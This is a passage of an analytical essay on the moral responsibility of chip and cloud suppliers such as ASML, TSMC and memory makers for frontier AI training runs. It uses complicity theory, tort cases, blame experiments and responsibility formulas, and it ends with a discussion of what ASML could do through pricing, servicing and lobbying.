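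Training a model is plausibly nonproxyable too, at least for a supplier that sells only parts or computing time. The lab trains the model, and ASML, TSMC and Nvidia help make the training possible. This preserves what is attractive in Hart and Honoré's principle, because it treats the lab's managers as people who make their own choices and leaves the lab to justify its decision to train. But ASML has to justify its own decision to sell, and what the lab will probably do with the chips is relevant to that decision.

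Gardner also follows English law in holding that an accomplice must actually help, so a failed attempt to help may be wrong but isn't complicity. A chip that sits in a warehouse contributes nothing to a training run, and neither does a lithography machine that prints only phone processors. But a supplier can be complicit even if the lab would have managed without it. Someone who lends a burglar tools has helped with the burglary even if the burglar could have broken in some other way.

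Bazargan-Forward, in *Complicity*, partly agrees with Gardner. He argues that ordinary causal responsibility can account for the standard cases of complicity, but he keeps a separate category for people who are answerable for others because of a relationship between them as agents. That category might include a cloud operator that has agreed to pursue a project jointly with a lab, but an ordinary sale of equipment wouldn't be enough to put a supplier in it.

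Whether Gardner or Kadish is right, the lab's free choice does not by itself clear its suppliers of responsibility. On Gardner's view, they can be responsible for what they contribute through the lab, and on Kadish's, for helping the lab even though they cause nothing.

### When the customer's choice is the danger

Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, answers the suppliers' defense more directly. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole some jewelry. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the decorator still had to pay, because the risk of a thief walking in is what makes it careless to leave a door unlocked. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, contains the same rule. If conduct is negligent because someone is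 likely to act in a certain way, that person's act does not excuse the negligence, even if it is a crime.

This rule also explains why responsibility has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* gives the example of a doctor who carelessly fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. A child is born, grows up and murders someone. The doctor isn't responsible for the murder, although it wouldn't have happened without the mistake. The natural explanation is that the carelessness was wrong because it risked an unwanted pregnancy, not a murder.

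*Novus Actus and Beyond* finds a similar limit in *Hughes*, a decision of the UK Supreme Court. Hughes was driving without a license or insurance when an overtired driver on heroin swerved into his path and died in the collision. The court held that Hughes hadn't caused the death in the sense the law required, because there was nothing wrong with how he drove.

If renting a cluster to a particular lab would be careless because the lab is likely to do something dangerous with it, the operator can't excuse itself by saying that the lab was the one that did it. But this applies only if there is a reason to call the sale careless. ASML's machines also make chips for phones, cars and hospitals, so selling one may be reasonable even though some of its chips will go to reckless labs. It is much harder to justify selling a reckless lab a product meant mainly for training, because the dangerous use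 is nearly the same as the intended one.

A court's likely ruling doesn't settle the moral question. *Proximate Cause Explained*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, argues that the court in a case on a gun dealer's liability most plausibly ruled as it did because it thought the dealer had behaved reprehensibly. It also argues that judges often make moral judgments covertly when they appear to be ruling on causes. If that is right, a court might find that the lab's decision broke the causal chain because it already thought the supplier was innocent, so it would be circular to cite that finding as proof of the supplier's innocence.

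### Enabling harm

Moral philosophers have traditionally distinguished doing harm, such as pushing someone into a river, from allowing it, such as walking past while he drowns. A chip supplier fits neither category, because it doesn't carry out the training run but isn't a bystander either. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, who write about responsibility for global poverty, place a third category, enabling harm, between the two. An enabler supplies something or removes an obstacle so that someone else, or a process already under way, can do the harm.

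The duty not to enable harm is arguably weaker than the duty not to do it. After the enabler has acted, someone else can still decide against the harm, so the potential victims have some protection left. Avoiding enabling harm can also be hard. Almost anything useful can help a wrongdoer, so a company that had to avoid every sale that might contribute to a wrong could hardly sell anything.

But the duty remains. A bystander who wants to prevent a wrong has to step in, whereas a supplier may only have to withhold its product. Gardner similarly thinks that everyone has reason to care about everyone's wrongdoing, but that people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. Stepping in to stop someone is typically harder and less effective than refusing to help him.

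Chip companies can't always refuse to sell without harming others, though. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines to TSMC, it would hurt everyone who uses advanced chips, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier training. So ASML more likely has a duty to ask questions, attach conditions or press for safeguards than to stop selling altogether. Refusing is a more realistic option for a cloud operator, which can turn down one training run and carry on serving its other customers.

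### One free decision or six?

Even if one free decision doesn't clear a supplier of responsibility, several might. The number of free decisions between ASML and a training run depends on how we count them. There is only one if we count just the decision to train, which the lab alone makes. Counting one decision for each company after ASML on the usual route gives four. The total rises to six if we include the server manufacturer that often assembles the hardware, and count the cloud operator's decision to buy the hardware separately from its later decision to rent it to a particular lab.

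Under Hart and Honoré's principle, the number of intervening decisions hardly matters. If TSMC's decision is enough to break the causal chain, the later decisions make no difference. If only the lab's decision counts, because it alone is a decision to do the dangerous thing, then ASML has the same excuse as a cloud operator that deals with the lab directly. Either way, the principle does not support the common feeling that ASML has a better excuse because it is further from the lab.

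Feinberg's principle explains that feeling better. Suppose each decision independently has a 70 percent chance of leading towards a training run. The chance that all of them do is then 24 percent with four decisions and 12 percent with six, so someone at the start of such a chain would have much less reason to expect a training run than someone only one decision away. But if the chance for each decision is 99 percent, the combined chance is still 96 percent with four decisions and 94 percent with six.

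The chip industry looks more like the second case. TSMC makes chips, Nvidia sells accelerators and cloud operators rent them out because that is how they earn their money. Their decisions also aren't independent, since strong demand from labs makes each of them more likely. And no particular cloud operator or lab has to agree, because ASML's machines can contribute to a training run through any of several. A customer's decision would weaken ASML's responsibility more if there were a real chance that the customer would refuse for safety reasons.

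A supplier far up the chain might also say that it relies on later companies, which know more about the customers, to turn away reckless ones. That is sensible if the later companies check. But if TSMC relies on Nvidia, Nvidia on the cloud operator, and the cloud operator on the lab, the later companies' decisions offer no protection, and a supplier that knows this cannot use the excuse.

### How people judge indirect harm

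Experiments suggest that people judge someone less harshly for causing harm through somebody else. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), Neeru Paharia and colleagues described a drug company with a barely profitable cancer drug that sold for $3 a pill. Some participants read that the company raised the price to $9. Others read that it sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Participants judged the first company more harshly for raising the price itself, although patients paid more when it sold the drug. But people who read both versions tended to condemn the sale more.

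Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) found a similar effect with real money in *Shifting the Blame*. In groups of four, one player could either choose between two ways of dividing the money or leave the choice to a second player. The fair option gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gave the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay to punish anyone in the group. When the division was unfair, most of the punishment fell on whichever player had chosen it, even if the first player had delegated the choice to the second.

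That fits Hart and Honoré's principle, since the second player chose freely. Lucas Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011) fits it less well. In his experiments, outside observers could punish a player for keeping money from a poorer one. They punished less when the transaction went through an intermediary, even a completely passive one. A passive intermediary doesn't make a free, deliberate and informed decision, so something other than respect for free choice must have made the observers more lenient.

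Neele Engelmann and Michael Waldmann (2022) offer a partial explanation for this effect in *How causal structure, causal strength, and foreseeability affect moral judgments*. In three studies with nearly 2,300 participants, they varied the number of causal steps between an action and an accidental harm. People judged the agent more leniently when the chain was longer, mainly because they thought the harm was less likely and harder to foresee. When the harm was equally likely and foreseeable, the length of the chain made little difference.

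We can't tell from these findings whether people are right to be lenient. The drug-price study gives a particular reason for caution, because participants reached opposite verdicts on the same conduct depending on whether they saw the alternative. The verdicts can't both be correct, and the people with less information gave the more lenient one. These participants were also judging price rises and small sums of money, not a chain of large companies that might contribute to a catastrophe. Someone who feels sure that ASML is too far away to be responsible should at least check whether they still feel sure after assuming that ASML can foresee the training runs as well as a cloud operator can.

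## How is responsibility divided when several suppliers are each necessary?

If a lab's free decision doesn't clear its suppliers of blame, several companies can be responsible for the same training run. If they split a fixed amount of blame, each additional supplier would reduce everyone else's share, and a long enough supply chain would leave each company with almost none. Memory and packaging are a good test of whether blame divides this way, because an accelerator needs both and they come mostly from different companies.

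### Memory and packaging

Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle : la crise de la RAM va durer* explains that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast because the connections between its stacked chips are very short. Each stack has over a thousand data lines, too many to run across an ordinary circuit board, so the stack has to sit right beside the processor.

Advanced packaging connects the processor to its memory. TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") process places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the fine wiring between them. The interposer sits on a substrate that connects the whole package to the server. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator joins two large processor chips to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The processors and memory are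 useless for training until somebody joins them, however many of each there are.

Some of the other inputs are obscure. Most high-end processors use an insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company better known for seasoning, between the layers of wiring in the substrate. Ajinomoto may be nearly as necessary to a training run as TSMC, though probably few people at AI labs have had reason to think about it.

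The three main HBM makers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, all expect memory to stay scarce. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has already allocated its whole 2027 output of HBM4 and expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue into 2028. Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) reports that SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 and has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter" in those two years than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

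New factories take years to build, and Samsung says that newer generations of HBM need larger chips with more metal layers. HBM also competes with ordinary memory for the same wafers. Still, these forecasts come from sellers who benefit when customers hurry to sign long contracts. Ganglani notes that SK hynix's shares have lost about half their value since midyear because investors fear a slowdown in AI spending. Such a slowdown would presumably ease the shortage.

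Packaging is scarce too. In July, TSMC described its CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was still short in September, when Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced production and packaging (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). But TSMC is expanding quickly. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates of just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. In October, TSMC's finance chief promised customers enough capacity to meet their demand (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*).

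Intel is preparing a competing packaging process, EMIB-T, for volume production in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, hinted in reply to an analyst that TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel and then couldn't get enough supply. So packaging is a chokepoint for now but may become less of one within a year or two.

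### Why the shares need not add up to one

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at Ned's bottle, and it takes both rocks to break it. Either could have saved the bottle by not throwing. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives each thrower the maximum degree of responsibility, 1, for a total of 2.

If there were only one memory maker, it and TSMC would be in the same position as Suzy and Billy, since either could prevent a training run by refusing to supply chips. Splitting the blame equally between them would let TSMC cut its share from half to a third by moving its packaging business into an independent company, even though it would still make the same processors and know just as much about their use. A company shouldn't be able to reduce its responsibility for making processors by changing who packages them.

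Compensation is different, because Ned lost a bottle worth $100 and shouldn't receive $200. But the law doesn't always divide the $100 between Suzy and Billy. Under the American rule of joint and several liability, Ned can recover all of it from Suzy if Billy can't pay. Chockler and Halpern cite a related principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink just because another also caused the injury.

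In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) separate causal contribution from moral responsibility. They want causal contributions to add up to one so that they can compare people's shares in an outcome. They don't require this of responsibility, because someone with a partial share in the cause might be fully responsible for the result. Blomberg's case of Stringer and Omar, who are both fully to blame for one killing, fits this view.

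### Three formulas for one supply chain

A hypothetical training run needs ASML, TSMC, one particular lab, at least one of three memory makers and at least one of four cloud operators. This ten-firm example leaves out Nvidia, Ajinomoto and many others to keep the arithmetic short.

The Shapley value is a way of dividing the gains from cooperation. If the ten firms join the project one at a time in random order, the firm whose arrival makes the run possible is called pivotal. A firm's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Exactly one firm is pivotal in each order, so the values add up to 1.

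A memory maker is pivotal if it joins after ASML, TSMC, the lab and at least one cloud, but before the other two memory makers. Leaving the clouds aside, the other six firms can join in 6! = 720 orders, and 3! × 2! = 12 of these fit, or one in 60. From this we subtract the probability that those six firms join in a fitting order but all four clouds join after the memory maker, because the run can't start without a cloud. That probability is 3! × 6! ÷ 10!, or one in 840.

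Each memory maker = 1/60 − 1/840 = 13/840 ≈ 0.015

The calculation for a cloud is similar. It has to join after ASML, TSMC and the lab but before the other three clouds, which has a probability of 3! × 3! ÷ 7!, or one in 140. Subtracting the cases in which all the memory makers join later gives:

Each cloud = 1/140 − 1/840 = 1/168 ≈ 0.006

The three memory makers and four clouds have 59/840 between them, or about 7 percent. ASML, TSMC and the lab have identical roles in the calculation, so they divide the rest equally:

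ASML, TSMC and the lab, each = (1 − 59/840) ÷ 3 = 781/2520 ≈ 0.310

Chockler and Halpern measure how close an outcome came to depending on one contributor. Their degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that contributor. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has degree 1, because the result would change if any one of them switched. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before the result depended on any one supporter's vote, so each supporter has degree 1/6. Anyone who didn't help cause the outcome has degree 0.

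In the invented chain, ASML, TSMC and the lab each have degree 1. If all three memory makers supply the run, two would have to drop out before the run depended on the third, so each has degree 1/3. If all four clouds supply it, each has degree 1/4 for the same reason.

Braham and van Hees propose a third formula. They list every group of contributors that would have been sufficient for the outcome and count how often each contributor is critical, meaning that the group would no longer be sufficient without it. There are 7 ways to include at least one memory maker and 15 ways to include at least one cloud, which makes 105 sufficient groups, and ASML is critical in all of them. A memory maker is critical only in the 15 groups where it is the sole memory maker, and a cloud only in the 7 where it is the sole cloud. Each firm's share is its count divided by 388, the total for all ten firms.

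| Firm | Shapley value | Chockler and Halpern | Braham and van Hees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, TSMC and the lab, each | 0.310 | 1 | 0.271 |
| Each of three memory makers | 0.015 | 1/3 | 0.039 |
| Each of four clouds | 0.006 | 1/4 | 0.018 |
| Total for all ten firms | 1 | 5 | 1 |

All three formulas rank the firms in the same order, and each gives a firm a lower score if more competitors could take its place. But they differ greatly in how much an available substitute reduces a supplier's responsibility. A memory maker's score is a third of ASML's on Chockler and Halpern's measure and a twentieth of ASML's on the Shapley value.

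Each formula has weaknesses. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a voter for the winner a degree of responsibility of 1 whether the vote is 1–0 or 100–99, although many people would call the responsibility more diffuse in the larger election. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this and suggest that the Shapley value might help. They also concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

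*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes another problem with Chockler and Halpern's measure. In its example, players 1 and 3 can together be responsible for an outcome, and so can players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of 1/2 on the measure, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value would be 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others. However, one can compare Chockler and Halpern's degrees across situations, while Shapley values only compare people within a single situation.

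Braham and van Hees object that the Shapley value depends on an assumption about how to combine two games. They see no reason to think causation works that way, since combining two situations can create an entirely new pattern of causes.

Shares are also hard to assign when one company does two jobs. Braham and van Hees imagine three firms that each dump a toxin in a river, any one of which would kill all the fish. Each firm has a third of the causal contribution. If one firm buys another and continues to dump both toxins, its share should be two thirds, not half, so they count actions rather than firms. TSMC both makes processors and packages them. If we count these as two necessary actions, TSMC's share in the invented chain rises from 0.271 to 0.426, while ASML's falls to 0.213. But we could equally count ASML's sale of the machine and its later servicing as two actions, and the formula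 has no rule for how finely to divide a company's work.

The score of 1/4 for each cloud also assumes that all four take part in the run. More often one cloud hosts it, and the others would have stepped in if it had refused. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. One rock is enough to break it, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0 because his rock never hits the bottle. Suzy's is either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether it is reasonable to imagine Billy's accurate throw missing. By the same reasoning, the cloud that hosts the run has either 1 or 1/4, and the other three have 0. So a host that claims 1/4 has to show that its competitors would have taken the job.

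### What a shortage does to the numbers

The calculations assume that a single memory maker could supply the whole run. This might be false during a shortage, because the other makers would have little memory to spare. The next table shows what happens if the run needs two of the three memory makers, or all three.

| Memory makers needed | Shapley value: ASML | Shapley value: each memory maker | Chockler and Halpern: ASML | Chockler and Halpern: each memory maker |
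|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.310 | 0.015 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 0.263 | 0.065 | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 0.166 | 0.166 | 1 | 1 |

A memory maker's responsibility rises on both measures as memory becomes scarcer, while ASML's Shapley value falls by almost half even though ASML hasn't done anything differently. It would be odd to blame ASML less because Samsung ran out of memory, though a smaller share would make sense if ASML were splitting a bill with more people.

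For any single run, the top row is probably the most realistic. CNews puts demand for HBM at about twice the supply, but a rich lab's suppliers can outbid other customers. If SK hynix refused to contribute to one run, the run would probably go ahead and another customer would go without memory. The bottom row is more realistic for the world's total training, since nobody could quickly replace SK hynix's entire output. ASML's centrality also depended on whether we considered one of its machines or all of them.

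A memory maker may not know which row applies. Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, degree of blame, which averages an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fires that bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. A memory maker that thinks the three rows are equally likely would have degree of blame 11/18, or about 0.61. If it has never considered that its memory might be used for training, its degree of blame is 0, unless we use the beliefs it ought to have had.

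### The lab counts the same as ASML

ASML and the lab have the same score in every column of the first table. This is strange, because the lab decides to train the model, while ASML may have sold a machine to a Taiwanese factory years earlier. The scores match because the formulas depend only on which combinations of firms are sufficient for the run, and ASML and the lab are identical in that respect.

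Braham and van Hees give a military example of the same problem. A junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner of war, and a senior officer who is present and could overrule him stays silent. The soldiers would not have acted without both the order and the silence, so each officer has half of the causal contribution. Braham and van Hees think the senior officer is clearly more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution. They conclude that causal shares are a guide to responsibility only when people are otherwise equally culpable.

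The result becomes even stranger if we describe the outcome as somebody training a frontier model. The lab is necessary for its own training run, but other labs could also produce this outcome. If eight labs each train such a model, each lab has a degree of responsibility of 1/8 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, against 1/3 for each memory maker. The Shapley values are about 0.001 for each lab and 0.029 for each memory maker. A company that sells memory chips would then be far more responsible than one that chooses to train the model, which can't be right.

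Both formulas measure how easily a firm can be replaced, and they do it more precisely than most people's intuitions. But neither can fully account for responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, though they think moral judgment requires both. Before calling a firm's score blame, we would have to multiply it by something like Lepora and Goodin's other factors, such as what the firm knew and how voluntarily it acted.

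### When nobody seems to be responsible

Each of the three memory makers can argue that the run would have happened without it, because the other two would have supplied enough. If this argument clears one of them, it clears all three, and nobody is responsible for supplying the memory. The reasoning must be wrong somewhere, because someone did supply it.

Braham and van Hees discuss three walkers who lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger, though two could have done it. No one walker's help was necessary, yet it would be absurd to say that none of them helped. Their solution is the NESS test, which counts an action as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actions that was sufficient for the result. Any two walkers form a sufficient set that needs both of them, so all three count as causes. A memory maker likewise passes the test because it is necessary to the set that includes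 ASML, TSMC, the lab, one cloud and no other memory maker.

A memory maker may still have been unable to stop the run. Some philosophers think that people are blameless for anything they had no power to prevent, but Braham and van Hees reject this. Suppose one liter of a toxin is enough to kill the fish in a river, and one firm dumps two liters while another dumps half a liter. The smaller polluter could neither have killed the fish alone nor saved them by stopping, but their formula still assigns it a fifth of the causal contribution, and they think it would be wrong to excuse it. This seems right when the polluter shouldn't be dumping the toxin anyway, but it is less obvious for a memory maker whose product has many harmless uses.

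Braham and van Hees go further and suggest that someone can be blameworthy without contributing anything, if only luck kept them from contributing. In their example, a voter supports a harmful proposal that passes without needing his vote, though his vote would have counted if the others had voted differently. Suppose Micron agrees to supply memory for a reckless run, but the lab's accelerators happen to contain only Samsung's. On this view Micron could still be to blame, although on Gardner's it wouldn't be complicit.

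Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also argue that philosophers are too quick to find cases in which a group is responsible but none of its members are. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they examine two problems with responsibility for collective decisions. There may be a void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, or responsibility may be fragmented, so that different people are responsible for different features of it. They show that for a large class of decision procedures, voids can be ruled out only by allowing fragmentation, unless one person acts as a dictator.

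That result is about collective decisions, and a supply chain isn't much like a committee. The lab decides to train the model and can see more of the overall process than any of its suppliers, so a complete responsibility void is unlikely. Fragmentation is a more serious worry. TSMC might accept responsibility for the quality of its chips and a cloud operator for the security of its data center, while neither accepts any for the danger of the model.

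### Could the memory makers refuse together?

A memory maker can't stop a run alone if the other two will supply it, but all three together could. If they acted as a single company, their combined Shapley value in the invented chain would rise from 0.046 to 0.246, and their degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure would be 1. This raises the question of whether they have a duty to act together, as three people on a beach might if it took all three to launch a lifeboat.

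Competition law makes it difficult for suppliers to refuse a customer jointly. Each company is generally free to choose its own customers, but an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customer may be an illegal boycott. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrict competition. Samsung and SK hynix (then called Hynix) have extra reason to be careful, since both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices.

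An agreement to restrict competition may be illegal even if it is meant to protect the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court struck down the ban and said that arguments about whether competition is bad for safety should be made to Congress. EU law is somewhat more flexible. It exempts some agreements with broader benefits, but the companies must show, among other things, that consumers get a fair share of those benefits and that the restriction is indispensable.

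Antitrust law restricts what the memory makers can agree with one another, but American law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together. They could jointly ask for rules that would bind all of them, and a government could then require safety conditions on sales that the companies couldn't agree among themselves without legal risk.

Each company can also set its own conditions without its competitors' agreement, and it risks fewer sales by doing so during a shortage. If demand for HBM is twice the supply, a memory maker that turns away one customer can probably sell the same chips to another. This is harder with capacity it has already promised under long-term contracts, which is more than half of SK hynix's for the next two years. But a memory maker negotiating new contracts could ask customers what they do to keep their chips out of reckless training runs.

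## Is ASML the most responsible supplier because nobody can replace it, or the least because it is furthest away?

Nearly every frontier training run relies on ASML's machines, but several other companies make, sell and install the chips before a lab can use them. Whether the reliance or the distance matters more depends partly on practical details, such as how long a new machine takes to affect a training run and what ASML could do to influence one.

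### The machine and its market

A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print:

Smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics gather, and k₁ covers the rest of the process. ASML's best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have an aperture of 1.35. If k₁ is 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometers in one exposure. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so at the same k₁ EUV machines can print features of about 12 nanometers, even with a much smaller aperture of 0.33. The newest EUV machines, called High-NA, have an aperture of 0.55 and can print features of about 7 nanometers.

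Chipmakers can print finer patterns with DUV light by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and defects. They still use DUV for most layers of a chip and save EUV for the most intricate ones.

An EUV machine makes its light by hitting droplets of tin with two laser pulses. The first flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV. Air absorbs EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of it, which leaves less than 3 percent after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). The machine therefore needs an extremely powerful light source and nearly perfect mirrors.

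Developing all this took ASML 17 years and $9 billion, according to the journalist Clive Thompson, cited in Matthew Yglesias's *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (2022). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gives much of the credit to outside specialists. *ASML-i juht*, ERR's Estonian summary of his interview with the Financial Times, reports that ASML buys each component from the best company in its field, which helped it solve problems that defeated Nikon and Canon.

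ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It sold 48 in 2025, four of them High-NA, according to the *Financial performance* section of its annual report. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines. It plans to add 30 percent in 2027 and may add another 30 percent in 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 a year.

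Even that won't meet demand. ASML (2026) reported a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, and MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) puts the EUV portion at €25.5 billion. At €240 million each, that is roughly 106 machines, or more than a year and a half of output at the 2026 rate. The buyers are a handful of chipmakers, mainly TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Intel. Export controls limit Chinese companies to older types of machine.

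### From an order to a training run

Suppose TSMC orders an EUV machine in October 2026. The table traces the machine from that order to the first training run on chips made with it. The last column lists the six free decisions other companies make along the way. Dates marked as estimates are educated guesses.

| Event | Date | Basis | Decisions by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC orders the machine | October 2026 | Assumption | |
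| ASML delivers it | Early 2028 | ASML is increasingly taking orders for 2028 | |
| It starts production | Autumn 2028 | Estimate: six months to install and test | TSMC uses it for AI chips |
| The first processor wafers are ready | Spring 2029 | ASML: up to six months per wafer | Nvidia orders the chips |
| TSMC joins processors and memory | Summer 2029 | Estimate: two months | |
| The accelerators run in a cluster | Late 2029 | Estimate: four to six months | A server maker assembles the hardware; a cloud operator buys it |
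| Training starts | Early 2030 | Estimate | The operator rents out the cluster; a lab trains |

More than three years pass between the order and the training run. This delay is a better excuse for ASML than the number of sales in between, because nobody in 2026 can tell how careful a lab will be in 2030. If only reckless runs are wrong, ASML can't know when it takes the order whether the machine will contribute to one.

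But ASML also services and upgrades machines already in factories, and it estimates that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Service and upgrades brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter, more than a quarter of its revenue. An upgrade that speeds up a machine today could affect a training run in little more than a year, and without maintenance the machine would stop printing chips. ASML therefore can't say that its part ended with a delivery years ago.

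ASML knows in general terms what the chips are for. In its annual report, it lists among the trends affecting its business that governments want their own AI, and explains that training local models requires more data-center hardware with leading-edge chips.

No reliable public figure seems to exist for the share of EUV-made wafers that become AI accelerators. ASML divides its sales by type of chipmaker. In the third quarter, logic companies, which make processors, bought 54 percent of its equipment by value and memory companies bought 46 percent, but both also make chips for phones and PCs.

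A rough calculation suggests that a single training cluster needs little EUV capacity. If a wafer yields 50 working processors and each accelerator uses two, as Nvidia's Blackwell does, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 4,000 wafers. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, that is 80,000 exposures. ASML rates its current standard machine at 220 wafers an hour, so one machine could do the work in about 15 days. Memory would add to the total, and real machines don't always run at full speed. Even so, a cluster ten times as large would occupy a few machines for a few months.

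If ASML stopped selling EUV machines tomorrow but kept servicing the old ones, labs could probably go on training frontier models for years by outbidding other buyers of chips. The next machine ASML ships is therefore much less essential than its past sales and current servicing, which are close to indispensable.

### What ASML could do

ASML could punish or reward a chipmaker by changing its place in the delivery queue. The effect would take years to reach an AI lab, and it would probably fall on the wrong products. A chipmaker with too few machines has to cut some orders, and it would have little reason to start with accelerators, since AI companies will pay more than almost anyone else for advanced chips. Buyers of phones or medical devices could lose out before any lab does.

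The queue for ASML's machines is more useful as a bargaining position. ASML has just finished negotiating what it calls value-based pricing with its main customers, which will raise prices from 2027. If ASML can do this during a shortage, it could also ask TSMC to accept safety terms, such as requiring TSMC's customers to keep records of who receives large numbers of accelerators. TSMC and Nvidia would have to carry out the terms, because ASML never sees those sales.

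Fouquet is wary of using this power. ERR reports that ASML doesn't intend to abuse its position or focus only on margins, because it wants to remain the sole supplier. Customers that felt bullied would presumably put more money into alternatives. That would hurt ASML, but it was willing to risk some resentment over prices.

Around 10,000 ASML employees support its machines day and night, and the company supplies the spare parts. If it withdrew this service from a factory, output would start to suffer long before a refused order had any effect. But the factory might use the same machine to make both AI accelerators and phone processors, so production of both would suffer. Withholding only the optional upgrades would do less damage, but would also do less to slow down AI training.

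Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and that it had reassured Dutch officials of this. Disabling them may make sense when the alternative is to let an invading army have them, but it would be far out of proportion as a response to one lab's training run.

Better information wouldn't entirely solve this problem. Even if ASML's software could recognize an accelerator's pattern on a wafer, the finished chip might be used to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model. Somebody would still have to check how the cloud operator and the lab use it.

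ASML does have a direct connection to one lab, Mistral. It invested €1.3 billion in the company, owns about 11 percent of it, and announced at the time that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, would join Mistral's strategic committee. That role lets ASML ask about safety before a training run begins, but it is advisory and gives ASML no say over OpenAI or Anthropic.

Lobbying may be ASML's most precise option, because a government can regulate large training runs without affecting phones. ASML already advises governments regularly on how the chip industry works, and it could use its reputation and expertise to support such rules without threatening to shut a factory.

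### A place to regulate, or just a toolmaker

Yglesias came to ASML while looking for a way to regulate AI. He observed that some labs believed their work might end in disaster but didn't take precautions such as keeping their systems physically separate from the internet. He blamed competition, because if one lab slowed down, a less responsible one would be more likely to get there first. Rules in the United States alone might just let Chinese companies win. But all modern chip factories need ASML's EUV machines, so he thought it might be possible to regulate AI through ASML.

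This is a good reason for governments to take an interest in ASML, but not a reason to blame it. Customs officers search for smuggled goods at a port because everything has to pass through it, without treating the port authority as the main culprit. Controlling EUV machines also gives less control over training in the short run than Yglesias's argument suggests, because chipmakers already own hundreds of them and making the chips for a training cluster takes so little machine time.

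On the opposing view, a toolmaker for a whole industry has no duty to police its customers' customers. A lathe maker doesn't investigate everyone who might buy a part from a factory that owns one of its lathes. ASML can't tell which chips will end up in hospitals and which in reckless labs. Its legitimacy would also be in question if it decided which AI models other people may train, because an unelected private company in the Netherlands would then have a veto over much of the world's computing.

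The toolmaker view is right about policing, since it would be odd for ASML to have a duty that it has neither the information nor the authority to carry out. But ASML could still have other duties. A lathe maker has thousands of customers and many competitors, so questioning its customers would achieve little. ASML has only a few EUV customers, who can't buy the machines elsewhere, and its executives discuss strategy with theirs. ASML could ask TSMC what it does about dangerous uses without having a veto over anybody's model.

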